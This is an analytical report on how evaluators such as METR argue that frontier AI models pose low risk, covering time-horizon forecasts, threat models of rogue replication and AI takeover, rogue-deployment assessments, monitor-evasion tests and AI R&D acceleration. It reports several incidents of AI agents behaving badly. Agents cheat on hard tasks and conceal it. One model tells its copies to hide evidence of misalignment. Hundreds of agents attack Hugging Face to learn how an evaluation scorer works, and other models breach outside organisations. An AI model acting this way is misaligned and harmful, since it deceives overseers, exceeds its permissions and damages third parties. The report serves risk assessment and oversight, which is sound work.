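The 0.1% came from an example of how much risk people might accept. If a developer may impose less than a 1% risk of catastrophe over its whole lifetime, each of the next few increases in scale may have to carry less than a 0.1% risk. (Ten independent risks of 0.1% add up to about 1%.) METR did not recommend the figure and noted that most industries would not tolerate a risk this high.

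No calculation connects one hour to 0.1%. METR said it had no defensible mapping from scores to safeguards, and offered the bound as "a very conservative ante". It considered low scores reassuring because most of its tasks were routine ones that a model would have to do reliably to gather resources and become hard to shut down. A model that succeeds at such tasks only 10% of the time has almost no chance of completing a project that links dozens of them. Even at 90% per task, it would complete 24 independent tasks in a row only 8% of the time. This is a good reason to worry less about unreliable models, but it doesn't justify setting the line at one hour instead of 20 minutes or four hours.

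More careful measurement would not have fixed this. METR wrote that most of the uncertainty would probably be about whether the threshold was in the right place, not about which side of it a model was on.

The margin below one hour is also smaller than it looks. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks hardly get harder for AI agents between two and 30 minutes. If a model has a five-minute horizon, most of its real margin therefore lies between 30 minutes and an hour, which is only a factor of two, even though its horizon is a twelfth of the bound.

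The bound was useful for about a year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour, although METR had changed its scoring method by then. For stronger models, METR needed an argument that allowed much longer horizons.

### Two threat models for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR made such an argument in November 2025 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the OpenAI coding model. METR considered two threat models:

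- In AI research automation, AI systems make AI researchers more than ten times as fast as they would be without AI, or cause a rapid "intelligence explosion" in some other way. Thieves or careless developers could then do much more damage with the resulting systems.
- In rogue replication, AI systems can acquire and keep the resources they need to operate independently of humans, and can prevent people from shutting them down.

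METR saw both as precursors to an AI takeover, in which AI systems disempower the world's governments and perhaps kill a large part of humanity. Researchers disagree widely about how likely this is. METR reasoned that a takeover is unlikely overall while AI systems lack the abilities these precursors require, though it acknowledged that there may be other routes to takeover.

Either precursor could arise inside a company before it releases a model. METR therefore assessed both the model it had tested and what OpenAI might develop over the next six months. In its earlier report on GPT-5, METR had cleared "incremental" development, which it defined as an improvement no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5. That definition made the conclusion partly circular, because a dangerous leap would not have counted as incremental. A fixed six-month period avoids this problem.

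### From a measurement to a forecast

The argument went through these steps:

1. METR measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. The new value fell between the predictions of a seven-month and a four-month doubling time, so METR judged the model to be on trend.
2. It recalculated the results on many random resamples of its data. Each resample gave a plausible horizon for the model and a plausible growth rate for OpenAI's models.
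3. It started the growth 60 days before the model's release, because OpenAI might already have had equally capable models in-house.
4. For each future date, it took the value that 97.5% of the projections fell below. For April 2026, this was 13 hours 25 minutes.
5. It judged that most other ways of projecting the same trend would give an upper bound below 20 hours.
6. It judged that a 20-hour horizon was still too short for either threat model, and concluded that the risk of AI takeover from OpenAI's models over the next six months was very low if the trend held.

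(The published text can appear to give the shift in step 3 as 604 days, but the 4 is a footnote mark, and the footnote gives 60 days. The arithmetic agrees. At a seven-month doubling time, 604 days of growth alone would turn 2 hours 42 minutes into about 19 hours, well above the published forecast of 13 hours 25 minutes.)

The forecast was cautious but could have been more so. It covered six months plus 60 days, or about eight months of growth. Starting from the central estimate, that growth gives about six hours at a seven-month doubling time and 10 hours 48 minutes at the four-month doubling time of the faster recent trend. Starting from the upper end of the confidence interval, it gives about 13 and 23 hours respectively. Combining the upper end with the faster trend would therefore have put the forecast above METR's 20-hour bound.

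METR supported step 6 by describing tasks that a model with a 20-hour horizon would still fail more than half the time, such as rebuilding a Flash video game after interacting with it, or setting up a language model to keep running when hardware fails. It had not built tests for either task. It also expected the 80% horizon to be about four times shorter, so agents would still fail more than a fifth of day-long tasks.

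METR based its argument about research automation on the time people spend checking AI-written code. In at least some areas, reviewing, correcting and understanding the code takes more than 10% of the time a person would have needed to write it. Even if the AI system writes instantly, checking that takes 10% of the original time limits the speedup to tenfold, and checking that takes 20% limits it to fivefold. A tenfold speedup would therefore require agents that do nearly all the engineering with very little supervision.

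METR argued that rogue replication would require an agent to carry out much more complex operations while police and fraud investigators tried to stop it. Agents that could complete hour-long programming tasks had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. METR's early-2025 trial had also found that AI gave experienced open-source developers little or no productivity benefit, when horizons were already about an hour. METR therefore treated benchmark results as a rough upper limit on what agents can do in the real world.

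### How the forecast held up

METR's later measurements of OpenAI's models are well below the forecast, although they come from the larger task suite that METR introduced in January 2026:

| OpenAI model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 3 hours 57 minutes | 41 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours 34 minutes | 55 minutes |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 6 hours 30 minutes | 47 minutes |
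| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5 hours 42 minutes | 54 minutes |

The new suite raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon by 46%. Raising the forecast by the same proportion gives roughly 20 hours, about three times the highest value in the table. Measurement error is unlikely to explain the difference. METR estimates that the uncertainty from its choice of tasks is often a factor of two in either direction, and doubling GPT-5.2's horizon gives only about 13 hours. METR's March 2026 correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so values first published in February may be slightly too high, which would make the forecast look more accurate than it was.

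This is a good result for METR's method, but the test is incomplete. METR's tracker has no time horizon for GPT-5.5, which far exceeded the AI Security Institute's trends for hacking. Of OpenAI's models from that spring, it is the most likely to have proved the forecast wrong. The forecast also covered models that OpenAI had built but not released, which outsiders cannot measure.

Anthropic's models had longer horizons. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached about 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, reached at least 16. These results do not contradict the forecast, which concerned only OpenAI, but someone who applied METR's verdict to all AI developers would have expected shorter horizons that spring. A rule-out should therefore name the developer it covers and its expiry date.

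### The required level that nobody measured

The forecast is the best-tested part of METR's argument, and premise 3 is the weakest. METR judged that 20 hours, the limit of its forecast, was below the horizon the two threat models require, but it did not say what that horizon is. Without that figure, nobody can calculate how large the safety margin was or know when a later model has no margin left.

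METR raised the time horizon it accepted from one hour in 2024 to 20 hours in 2025. The two statements are consistent, because METR never claimed that danger begins at one hour. It also had more experience with deployed agents by 2025. But it made the change after models had passed the old horizon, and it had no experiment showing that the longer one was safe. Ordinary measurement error could also eliminate the margin between a forecast of 13 hours 25 minutes and the 20-hour horizon. If human times were wrong by the 2.3-fold factor that ErnestScribbler considers plausible, that forecast could mean about 31 hours.

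Naam argues that agents do much worse on research tasks inside OpenAI and Google than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap between forecasts and real work is growing. This supports METR's use of the horizon as an upper limit. But the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that agents can do serious harm in the messy conditions that METR expected to hold them back.

The best evidence on AI research automation comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's models had improved on a benchmark index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Yet staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times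 as productive.

The first figure, 1.9, is far below METR's tenfold line and the second, 12, is above it, but they measure different things. The 1.9 compares Anthropic with its own earlier pace, when its researchers already had some help from AI, so it understates AI's total effect. The 12 is a personal estimate from informal polls and interviews, and METR's earlier research found that people judge such effects poorly. The benchmark figure deserves more weight, but a threat model that refers to researchers becoming "ten times as fast" has to specify how to measure that speed.

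The staff estimates also show that METR's argument that the time spent reviewing code limits the speedup assumes people will keep reviewing it in detail. If researchers come to trust their agents and stop checking the code, their work could speed up more than tenfold without any increase in the agents' horizon, and they would be less likely to notice when something went wrong.

An assessor could instead base the rule-out on a specific missing ability. In METR's November 2026 tests, models did worse on work that requires judgment. Newsroom America explains that developers cannot easily use reinforcement learning to improve such work, because nobody can quickly and clearly tell whether, for example, a researcher picked a good topic. This is a reasonable reason to rule out fully automated research in the near future, but a poor one to rule out large speedups, because people can supply the judgment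 themselves. At Anthropic, progress nearly doubled while human researchers were still in control.

In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) similarly criticized Anthropic's case that its automated research posed little risk. METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion, partly because it overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. METR's tenfold threshold could also miss such an acceleration. A threefold speedup would not cross it, but would shorten the time available for preparing safeguards. If progress runs at 1.9 times the rate an assessor assumed, a margin meant to last six months lasts about three.

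To measure the required level, testers could build a set of tasks from each threat model and run it on models with different horizons. If models began to pass most of the replication tasks at a horizon of 30 hours, for example, the assessor could set R at 30 hours. The result would still depend on how realistic the tasks were, but others could check it.

### What OpenAI's assurances supported

METR's argument about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also relied on statements that only OpenAI could make. METR did not verify them and assumed they were true:

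| What the argument needed | What OpenAI told METR | What would follow if it were false |
|---|---|---|
| The test showed the model's full ability | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically | The true horizon could be well above 2 hours 42 minutes |
| The model's written reasoning was informative | OpenAI had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Finding no sign of deliberate underperformance would mean little |
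| The model was on trend | Its abilities matched what OpenAI expected from the growth in training computing | The forecast could be too low |
| The 20-hour bound was reasonable | Confidential information about METR's assumptions | Outsiders cannot tell |
| The model had no easy chance to tamper with evidence or security | OpenAI did not rely on it for critical safety or evaluation work, and people oversaw its security-critical tasks | The model could have interfered with the evidence |

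These assurances mostly support premises 4 and 5. METR's own robustness checks supported some of the same points, and METR chose the 60-day shift before OpenAI gave it any information on the subject. But METR cited the confidential information as one reason to trust the 20-hour bound, so an outside reader cannot fully check that step.

OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR said it had not changed its conclusions or tone after OpenAI's review, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An assessor who receives such assurances should ask for them in writing, record which premise each one supports, and check whether the verdict would still hold if any one of the assurances were false.

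### The argument for GPT-5.6 Sol

By June 2026, METR no longer had a reliable measurement to start from. Its estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated cheating. The upper estimates are far above 20 hours, but METR had never said what horizon the threat models require, so it had no threshold to compare them with.

METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend and benchmark scores from OpenAI, the same evidence that had led it to place Sol near the best existing models.

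The argument for Sol is weaker than the one for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In November 2025, METR used its own measurement to check that model against the trend before projecting the trend forward. For Sol, the trend partly substituted for a missing measurement, so it could not show whether Sol had departed from that trend. The comparison with existing models is reassuring only if those models are safe, and even then, several small steps could add up to a dangerous model.

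The conclusion was also narrower. METR had previously argued that a tenfold speedup was unlikely within six months, but for Sol it argued only against full automation. It gave no forecast in hours and no separate assessment of rogue replication. Its conclusion may well have been right, since AI had only about doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic by October, but METR based it much more on general judgment than on a test of Sol.

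METR was more hesitant about Anthropic's models from the following month. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. When a model may already have crossed the threshold, an assessor can no longer rule out danger on the grounds that the model is below it.

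### Harms the argument cannot exclude

A low general score rules out only harms that require an ability the model lacks. METR said that its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not cover misuse, biological and other mass-casualty weapons, persuasion or the effects of widespread use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) treats the same model as High capability in biology and chemistry. The model scored 77% on questions about tacit laboratory knowledge, close to the expert consensus score of 80%. It could answer a scientist's questions even though it could not finish a 20-hour software project.

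The same is true of hacking. OpenAI placed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High in cybersecurity but expected a model to cross that threshold soon. In February 2026, within METR's six-month forecast period, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, though that model's measured time horizon was only six and a half hours. METR's conclusion about takeover could still be right, but it did not rule out a person using the model to break into networks.

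A low horizon also cannot exclude:

- harm from a specialised system that is exceptionally good at one dangerous task and poor at the software tasks in the test
- attacks that need only one success in many attempts, since METR's 2024 tasks mostly represented routine work that an agent must do reliably
- sabotage inside an AI company, which METR had assessed for GPT-5 but left out for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max because a convincing assessment might need much closer cooperation with the developer
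- harm after a sudden break in the trend, such as an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing

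## Assessing systems that capability scores cannot clear

Once a system may be able to cause a harm, an assessor also has to ask whether it would try and whether anyone would stop it. A simple formula shows how these questions fit together:

chance of harm = chance that it is able × chance that it then tries × chance that nobody then stops it

A rule-out argument relies on the first factor, ability, being close to zero, so the other two hardly matter. If the system is certainly able, keeping the overall probability at 0.1% requires something like a 2% chance that it tries and a 5% chance that nobody stops it. Both are harder to measure than ability. Errors in the two estimates are also likely to be correlated, since a system that hides its tendencies during tests may also hide its actions afterwards.

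### Means, motive and opportunity

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers all three factors at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR asked whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored the models.

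METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions that agents could take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards.

Capability scores are evidence of a system's means, or what it is able to do. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, such as working out how to mimic sunlight. Agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They did much worse at work that required strategic judgment, stealth or anticipating an opponent.

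A general autonomy score would have missed Claude Opus 4.7's weakness at making money. *Landmark new METR report* (Wiblin, 2026) recounts that the best models completed almost all of METR's software tasks, even ones that take a professional 10 or 20 hours. Yet Opus 4.7 earned nothing in four attempts when given four days of internet access, $5,000 and instructions to make as much money as possible.

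A more specific test gave a similar result. A METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic collected 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for evading its monitoring, and the company's best internal models scored near chance at telling them apart. But the set is so small that a model able to judge 65% of such strategies correctly would still get 17 or fewer of the 32 right about one time in nine.

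To assess motive, METR relied mainly on actual incidents and gave little weight to behavioural benchmarks or staged demonstrations. It collected incidents from system cards, private company reports and its own tests, then rated how far each agent had knowingly exceeded its limits and how much it had tried to conceal this. On hard tasks, agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish the work or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

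Wiblin explains that developers reward models for convincing a grader that they have solved a problem, and usually limit the models' computing power. The "motive" here is therefore fairly ordinary, since taking extra computing power can help a model finish its task and earn the reward.

Task difficulty strongly affects how often agents cheat. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one programming task once METR had made it hard enough, far above the rates companies usually report. If an agent cheats on 1% of ordinary tasks and 80% of very hard ones, and one task in 50 is very hard, its overall rate is about 2.6%. The very hard tasks account for over 60% of that cheating, and a tester who left them out would find a rate of only 1%.

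As for opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality.

### Small and robust rogue deployments

METR concluded that in February and March 2026, agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but did not have the means to make them highly robust. The agents could not hide a large deployment from an active investigation, or keep one running while the company made a high-priority effort to shut it down.

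The second conclusion is still a rule-out argument, but it depends on a particular missing ability instead of a low time horizon. It may also go out of date quickly, because METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. But any company could withdraw without public notice before approving the release of its non-public information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left. The companies could also remove or anonymise details, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledged that it sometimes omitted unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that it avoided drawing attention to differences between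 companies.

These limits make the reassuring conclusion harder to trust than the worrying one. The companies had little reason to let METR exaggerate the chance of a small rogue deployment, but they might have preferred to leave out evidence of a larger danger. METR stood by both conclusions. In the forum post *total research transparency would be nice*, an assessor who had just run such an exercise complained that outside evaluators have to justify in advance every piece of information they want to publish.

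METR planned a similar exercise for late 2026, and its website now lists one for August to October. The published work that best fits those dates is its 11-week study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR does not appear to have published a second assessment of rogue deployments at all four companies.

For future work, METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes three kinds of analysis:

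- **Alignment:** what a developer's internal incidents show about its models, and whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse problems.
- **Control:** whether its internal agents could get away with serious harm without anyone catching them.
- **AI research acceleration:** how much automation is speeding up the growth of its models' capabilities.

The first largely corresponds to motive, and the second combines means and opportunity. The third helps an assessor judge how soon to repeat the other two.

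### Testing whether AI has doubled the pace of research

Anthropic's capability threshold for this acceleration, as quoted by SiliconANGLE, is "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic tests for a sustained doubling caused by AI. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal by the time it reaches this threshold, and to monitor everything that happens inside its own AI development.

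The evidence behind Anthropic's February 2026 assessment included private tests of research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a staff survey, according to the updated review by METR (2026). In its original review, METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because too few people had answered, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence, including its own evaluations of Opus 4.6.

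Output is also a poor measure of acceleration. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day as before, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain.

Anthropic also has a general capability index, the AECI, which is its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Here, how fast the index rises matters more than its level. If the score of a company's best model used to rise 10 points a year and now rises 19, the company is making 1.9 years of its former progress each year. A constant error in every score would not affect this rate, but saturation would make progress look slower. This is a concern at Anthropic because its clearest evaluations no longer register improvements, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters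 off*.

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic judged that its research had sped up significantly but had not yet doubled in speed. SiliconANGLE notes that the company was less confident of this than before. METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewed about 15 key staff.

METR based its finding of a 1.9-fold acceleration on an index called the AECI. In November, METR published a broader estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

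METR's best guess was that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. 80,000 Hours adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted.

These estimates leave Anthropic very close to its threshold. If the pace is twice the earlier rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to:

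1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8 times the earlier rate

This is just short of a doubling. But Anthropic's threshold refers to the pace before AI sped up research, and its researchers already had some help from AI in 2024 and 2025. If that help had made them only 11% faster, the total effect of AI would now be 1.8 × 1.11, or about 2. METR's range for the overall pace gives AI-caused rates from 1.24 to 2.6 times the earlier rate, so we can't tell from this calculation whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

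In its review, METR said only that a crossing was plausible. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, was more definite. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes her as saying that it looks as though the threshold "has already been crossed".

The public cannot check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages and disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

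Some of the redacted material concerned bottlenecks. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this assessment because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Even the public index result relies on models that outsiders cannot test. According to thezvi, the scores of released models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by growth at the old rate, but the scores of newer internal models do not.

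### The shorter evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5

METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 shows how much less an assessor can learn from a short test before release. METR (2026) asked whether using the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR had 10 business days to test the model and used five tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly and a task that involved judging conceptual arguments.

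METR drafted the published summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. The summary does not state whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold, and METR did not assess the model's alignment. Anthropic's system card nevertheless describes external testing as "consistent with" its finding of no sustained twofold acceleration. The testing may be consistent with that finding, but it is weak support because METR had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold.

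| Anthropic's judgment | What METR could use | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026: very low risk from automated research | The Risk Report and some non-public material | Agreed, but found the evidence in the report inadequate |
| August 2026: no twofold acceleration yet | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Low risk, but the company had plausibly crossed its threshold |
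| September 2026: still no sustained twofold acceleration | 10 business days of access to Opus 5.5, among other evidence | No verdict on the threshold |

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while taking part in a cyber evaluation. In a brief independent investigation published on 26 August, METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, and that their main motive seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

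GPT-5.6 Sol's High cybersecurity rating and long but uncertain time horizon had already shown that OpenAI's models were very capable. Because the attack involved an unreleased model, these results reflect OpenAI's technology at the time and may not describe the agents responsible. The results made the attack more believable but did not show it was likely.

The best warning came from observations that neither score included. In June, METR reported that Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour. In some incidents that OpenAI had shared with METR, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. Neither the horizon nor the cyber rating measured whether agents would attack an outside company to learn about their own test, what hundreds of agents might do together, or whether the test environment would contain them.

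METR found the visible misconduct reassuring about OpenAI's ability to catch catastrophic misalignment, because the company had detected and reported it. METR added that it could be more worried by a future model with far fewer visible problems, since that model might have learned to evade detection. This reasoning makes some sense, but it means that neither good nor bad behaviour in a test can settle the question. METR acknowledged that a traditional pre-release evaluation could not settle it either, because an assessor would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

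The Hugging Face attack weakens METR's reassurance. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. This is a long delay if an assessor is relying on the developer to notice and stop harm.

Anthropic had a problem similar to OpenAI's. In July, it disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. After the incidents, METR (2026) did an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties.

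These cases also matter for assessors, who need to check whether a test could harm outsiders before running it on a capable agent. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) argued in September that policymakers need reliable, factual information about what people have observed AI systems do.

### How Anthropic argues that misalignment risk is low

Anthropic builds its August case from eight claims that cover ability, tendencies and safeguards. It argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment across all situations. It expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about, and argues that its safeguards would probably limit the harm if a model did misbehave. Anthropic lists as limitations that its models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests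 more often, than it believes.

This structure is more useful than a single score because a reader can see which claim a new incident weakens. But several of the claims may fail together. If models recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, its evidence about both their tendencies and their covert capabilities becomes less reliable. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during the company's review.

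Anthropic broadened its alignment tests for Opus 5.5 to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents (*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). The change is sensible because hard tasks bring out much of the worst behaviour. The model achieved the best result so far on the company's automated behavioural audit. But in separate agentic tests, run without the additional safeguards used in production, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic compared. An assessor therefore has to ask which tendency matters for the threat model, just as they would ask which ability matters.

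### Assessing the company or the model

METR argues that periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising for assessing misalignment than tests of one model at its public release. Wiblin gives three reasons. A model's opportunity to cause harm depends on the company's systems, so tests of the model alone cannot measure it. Agents are now reliable enough that assessors can no longer ignore motive and opportunity. Companies may also use much stronger models internally than the ones they sell.

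Events since then have strengthened the third reason. Anthropic said in August that it did not plan to release Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. By November it had trained two more internal models, Model 3 and Model 4, according to The Indian Express. Testing only before release would miss any model the company keeps internal. The EU's Code of Practice requires lighter tests during development, which is an exception to Wiblin's claim that transparency laws cover models only once companies start selling them to the public.

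The case for testing each model before release is stronger when the danger comes from its users. Release gives many more people access, permanently if the developer publishes the weights. A model may also have an unusual strength in biology or hacking that a company-wide assessment would miss.

Periodic assessments also go out of date. METR published its first one on 19 May, but it covered the period up to 16 March, 64 days earlier. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by about 44% in 64 days. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview during that gap.

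A developer should therefore do both. It should test a new model before the model's agents start working widely inside the company, rather than waiting until release. The Hugging Face attack is the clearest reason to test this early, because the model involved had not been released. A periodic assessment can then examine how the company's models, permissions and monitoring work together.

Such an assessment requires far more access than a test of one model, and the company decides whether to grant it. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic has promised six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers, but notes that this falls far short of the independence expected of bank examiners. thezvi supports a suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could give lawmakers the full acceleration report without the company's consent.

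## Combining the results in one decision

An assessor may have a biology result, a hacking result, a time horizon, and some evidence about the system's behaviour and safeguards. To make one decision from these results, such as whether to release the system, the assessor needs a rule for combining them. Different rules can lead to opposite decisions about the same system.

### Five possible rules

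Suppose the assessor has set a threshold for each named danger and another for general autonomy. "Acting" here means adding safeguards, running further tests or holding back a release. The assessor could:

- act if any result crosses its threshold
- act only if a risk-focused result and the autonomy score both cross
- average the results and act if the average is too high
- let high autonomy raise the rating for each named danger
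- estimate the probability and size of the harm, and act if the expected harm is too high

Acting when any one result crosses its threshold misses few dangerous systems but causes many false alarms. If a harmless system takes five tests, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, it has a 23% chance of crossing at least one threshold. Requiring two results to cross reduces false alarms but misses more dangerous systems. If two tests each have an independent 90% chance of detecting a real danger, both will detect it only 81% of the time.

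The choice between these two rules should depend on the threat model. If a harm can happen in either of two ways, one high result is enough reason to act. If it requires two abilities at once, a system that lacks one of them cannot cause the harm that way, so it makes sense to act only when both results are high.

### Three invented systems

Three hypothetical systems have risk-focused results on a scale where 100 is the threshold. The autonomy threshold is a 50% time horizon of 10 hours, and the autonomy suite cannot reliably measure time horizons longer than 16 hours.

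| System | Biology | Hacking | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 110 | 40 | 1 hour |
| Worker | 60 | 75 | More than 16 hours |
| Allrounder | 95 | 95 | 9 hours |

Adviser needs biology safeguards, because a person can use its advice even if the model's horizon is short. Worker needs further tests for hacking and loss of control, and close supervision until the results are in. Allrounder is so near every threshold that measurement error could easily hide a crossing. If each of its three true values has an independent 30% chance of being above its threshold, there is a 66% chance that at least one is. The assessor should retest Allrounder or treat it as having crossed a threshold.

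Three of the rules need some extra numbers:

- **Averaging:** Each hour of the horizon counts for 10 points, and the assessor averages these points with the higher of the two risk-focused results. This gives Adviser 60, Worker at least 117.5 and Allrounder 92.5.
- **Raised rating:** A horizon of 10 hours or more adds 30 points to each risk-focused result. Worker's hacking result rises to 105 and its biology result to 90.
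- **Expected harm:** The limit is $1 billion of added damage a year. Suppose ten people a year attempt a biological attack, each has a 0.1% chance of success without AI, and a success causes $100 billion of damage. If Adviser raises the chance to 0.3%, it adds 10 × 0.2% × $100 billion, or $2 billion a year. If Allrounder raises it to 0.28%, it adds $1.8 billion. Nobody can do this calculation for Worker yet, because the main concern is what it might do unattended, and the assessor hasn't tested that.

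| Rule | Adviser | Worker | Allrounder | Misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any result crosses | Act | Act | Don't act | Allrounder |
| Both kinds cross | Don't act | Don't act | Don't act | All three |
| Average | Don't act | Act | Don't act | Adviser and Allrounder |
| Raised rating | Act | Act | Don't act | Allrounder |
| Expected harm | Act | No answer | Act | Worker |

Averaging fails for Adviser because its short horizon offsets its dangerous biology result. The verdict on Worker is also unreliable, because it depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose the assessor gives 25 points for each doubling of the horizon instead of 10 points for each hour, and keeps 10 hours at 100 points. A 16-hour horizon is then worth 117 points and Worker's average is 96, so the assessor wouldn't act unless the true horizon was at least 20 hours.

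The easiest way to catch Allrounder is to lower the threshold for action from 100 to 90. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, recommend such a margin to allow for uncertainty in risk estimates and in how well safeguards work. But if autonomy also raises every rating, the margin can trigger unnecessary safeguards. Worker's biology result, for example, rises from 60 to 90, which would call for biology safeguards even though Worker is poor at biology. The assessor should therefore add points for autonomy only where it makes that particular harm worse.

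(These systems were chosen to expose the weaknesses of each rule, so the table doesn't show how often each rule would fail in practice.)

### How autonomy affects each harm

Autonomy is mostly irrelevant to biological advice because the person does the laboratory work, so a low autonomy score should never reduce the biology rating. Multiplying the two would be a serious mistake. Adviser's horizon is a tenth of the autonomy threshold, so multiplying would cut its biology result from 110 to 11.

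An agent that orders materials or runs design software itself belongs in a separate threat model with its own tests. A model that only advises users might be harmless under that threat model but still need safeguards for its advice.

For cyberattacks, how to combine the results depends on who directs the attack. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) distinguish "uplift", where the AI system helps a human attacker, from "autonomy", where it carries out the whole attack. They test uplift with standalone hacking puzzles and autonomy with PACEbench, a set of simulated attacks that includes networks with several machines.

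If a person directs the attack, autonomy multiplies the number of attacks that person can run. Someone who has to guide every step might manage one attack a day with a 40% chance of success. If agents could run 100 attacks a day without guidance, each with a 5% chance, the attacker would average five successes a day instead of 0.4. An attack that nobody directs requires autonomy, because an agent that cannot continue alone will not finish.

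Skill at hacking single machines is a poor guide to whether an agent can finish an attack that spans several. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model Liu and colleagues tested, scored 0.59 out of 1 on attacks on single vulnerable machines. It scored 0.37 on networks with several machines, some of them harmless distractions, and 0.13 on attacks where it had to break into one machine to reach the next. Newer models are much stronger, as the Astra results on Zero Energy showed.

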